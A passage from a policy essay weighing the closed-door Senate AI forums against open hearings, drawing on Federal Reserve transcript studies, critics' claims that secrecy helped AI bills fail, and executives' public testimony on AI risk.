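In the roadmap, the hosts defended the format as a way to get experts to challenge each other candidly. The best evidence that privacy can encourage such candor comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, the US Federal Reserve group that sets interest rates.

For years, staff taped the committee's meetings to help them write the minutes. Most members apparently did not know that transcripts survived. Under pressure from Congress in 1993, Chairman Alan Greenspan disclosed that the transcripts existed, and the Federal Reserve agreed to publish them after a delay of about five years. Researchers could therefore compare how members talked before and after they learned that their words would be published.

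Ellen Meade and David Stasavage did so in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008). They used the transcripts to code whether each member voiced disagreement with the interest rate that Greenspan proposed. After 1993, members became less likely to disagree with him aloud. This directly supports the hosts' case, because a group that hides its doubts may make worse decisions. However, a simple before-and-after comparison has a weakness, because the economy and the committee's membership also changed in those years, and either could have reduced disagreement.

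Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat dealt with this problem in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018). They reasoned that newer members, who still had reputations to build, should react more strongly to publication than experienced ones. An outside event that changed everyone's behaviour equally would not affect the gap between the two groups. They used software to sort the words in the transcripts into topics and measured how the gap changed after 1993.

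The paper found two opposite effects. When the committee discussed the state of the economy, newer members covered more topics and used more figures, which suggests they had prepared better. When it debated what to do, they joined in less and kept closer to Greenspan's subjects. The paper then estimated how far each member's topics influenced what others talked about later. By this measure newer members became more influential, so the paper concluded that the benefit of better preparation probably outweighed the harm of greater conformity.

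Some of this should carry over to AI executives. They have at least as much reason as a central banker to be careful in public, since a frank admission could bring lawsuits, new regulation or lost customers. They might therefore gain even more freedom to speak than a central banker would in a truly private room. For example, an executive who thought a rival's model was dangerous might say so only there.

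But the September forum was not much like the committee before 1993. The bankers thought no record of their words would survive, while the executives had competitors in the room and reporters waiting outside. The bankers also met regularly and had to reach decisions together, which gave them a reason to air their doubts. Most executives came once, decided nothing and wanted to make a good impression on people who might regulate them, which they had reason to do even behind closed doors.

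The benefit of better preparation may not carry over well to the executives either, since large companies have staff to prepare them for any meeting with senators. It might have applied more to the senators, who would have had a reason to ask better questions if voters could later read them.

One compromise would have been to publish transcripts after a delay. With the Federal Reserve's five-year delay, the public could have read the first forum's transcript in 2028, when most of the commercial secrets in it would be out of date. Even a delayed transcript can discourage open disagreement. Meade and Stasavage found that disagreement fell at the Federal Reserve even though members knew nobody outside would read their words for five years. But a transcript would have preserved evidence for researchers. The two studies were possible only because the Federal Reserve had kept typed transcripts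 of its old meetings, and nobody can do similar research on the forums unless recordings or transcripts exist that the hosts have not disclosed.

A stronger reason than candour for closing part of a meeting is that some information about AI is dangerous. Amodei could not responsibly have explained in public which steps towards a biological weapon a model could supply. A committee can hear such details in a closed session, keep a transcript and take the rest of the evidence in public. In December 2026, lawmakers questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about a possible risk to national security in one private hearing and one public one, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The danger of disclosure would justify closing perhaps half an hour of the eighth forum, but not a general discussion about jobs or copyright.

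### Whether secrecy helped legislation fail

In June 2023, Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg wrote to Schumer for the Center for AI and Digital Policy to ask for open meetings. They made the most serious charge against the forums three years later, when Democrats were about to take control of the Senate. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) argued that Schumer had made "a consequential mistake".

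While Schumer was majority leader, bills on deceptive election material, high-risk AI systems and personal data all failed despite support from both parties. He blamed Republicans for walking away from negotiations. Hickok and Rotenberg replied that the closed meetings "contributed to the outcome", because without public hearings the press and public understood little about the proposals or why Congress needed to act.

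The charge is partly justified. The forums occupied the Senate's leader and many of its best-known witnesses for three months. If Musk, Altman and Zuckerberg had spent a day answering questions on television, voters would probably have heard much more about AI policy. Hickok and Rotenberg are also right that the hosts gave more definite support to funding than to safeguards. The roadmap has a whole section on risk, so they exaggerate when they say it included little about guardrails, but most of the requests in that section are only to consider or explore something.

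Their account of the cause is less convincing, because outsiders could put evidence before the Senate in public hearings and legislation still failed. The July session with Amodei was the Judiciary Committee's fifth hearing on AI that year, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* (2023). Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) reported his warning about biological weapons and the longer-term risk to humanity the same day. Hickok herself had testified before a House committee in March, and the record of Altman's hearing reproduces a report of more than 1,200 pages from her and Rotenberg's organisation.

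If secrecy was an important cause, bills that grew out of public hearings should have done better. Hawley and Blumenthal held open hearings and introduced a bill to let people sue AI companies, but it did not become law in that Congress either. Hawley had complained at the July hearing that senators talked a great deal about Big Tech but made "absolutely zero movement" towards a vote on meaningful legislation. He meant social media companies, whose executives had been answering questions in televised hearings for years.

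The public was also aware of AI. Hickok and Rotenberg cite the Pew Research Center's finding that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in June 2026. But Pew had already found the same 52 per cent in August 2023, a month before the first closed forum. People may still have been worried without knowing which bills to support, and public hearings might have helped with that.

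Other explanations need less guesswork. Republicans controlled the House when the forums took place, so any law required the agreement of both parties. From 2025 they also controlled the Senate, and AP reported that they had mostly supported innovation over safeguards while President Trump resisted anything that might slow the industry. As late as December 2026, lawmakers had no consensus on which core ideas to put into a law or whether federal rules should override state rules, and a transcript from 2023 would not have settled that dispute.

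The forums may have contributed a little to the failure of legislation, for instance by using up months in which committees could have worked on bills in public. A claim that modest is hard to disprove. Showing a large effect would require evidence that particular senators would have voted differently under more public pressure, and Hickok and Rotenberg offer none. They had also opposed closed meetings from the beginning, so the failure suited their argument.

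### Whether public warnings made up for it

A defender of the forums could reply that the public lost little, since the executives were giving the same warnings in public. Altman and Amodei had both testified under oath before September. Musk told Fox News in 2023 that AI could lead to "civilization destruction", according to AP, so his reported warning at the first forum was hardly new. Amodei later put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, which is blunter than anything in Kaplan's text for the eighth forum.

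Executives were sometimes more specific in public, too. The day before the first forum, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Judiciary subcommittee that advanced models should need licences and that an independent agency should oversee AI, according to Tech Policy Press. He then attended the forum, where Schumer's show of hands established only that everyone favoured some role for government. The open hearing is therefore a far more useful source on what Microsoft was asking for.

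The reply works for the general message that AI may be very dangerous, but less well for the details, where companies' statements change with the audience. Clark and Amodei gave very different warnings in public settings only a week apart. There is no good reason to assume that these executives said the same things in private.

*Written testimony of Helen Toner* (Toner, 2024), submitted for a Senate hearing on what insiders knew, gives another reason for doubt. Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, focused on subjects where she saw a gap between the discussion inside leading AI companies and the discussion outside. If she was right, what executives say in public is an unreliable guide to what they tell each other. This does not show that they told the senators more than they told the public, but a record would have allowed people to compare.

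Altman's public testimony allows such a comparison. In May 2023 he embraced regulation at a Senate hearing. Two years later, at another hearing, he and other technology executives urged senators to take a hands-off approach, which Tech Policy Press called a notable shift in posture. Because both hearings were public, senators could have asked him what had changed his mind. The first forum took place between the two hearings, four months after he had asked for a licensing agency. If he already had doubts by then, the senators in the room may have heard the first sign of them, but nobody outside the room can tell.
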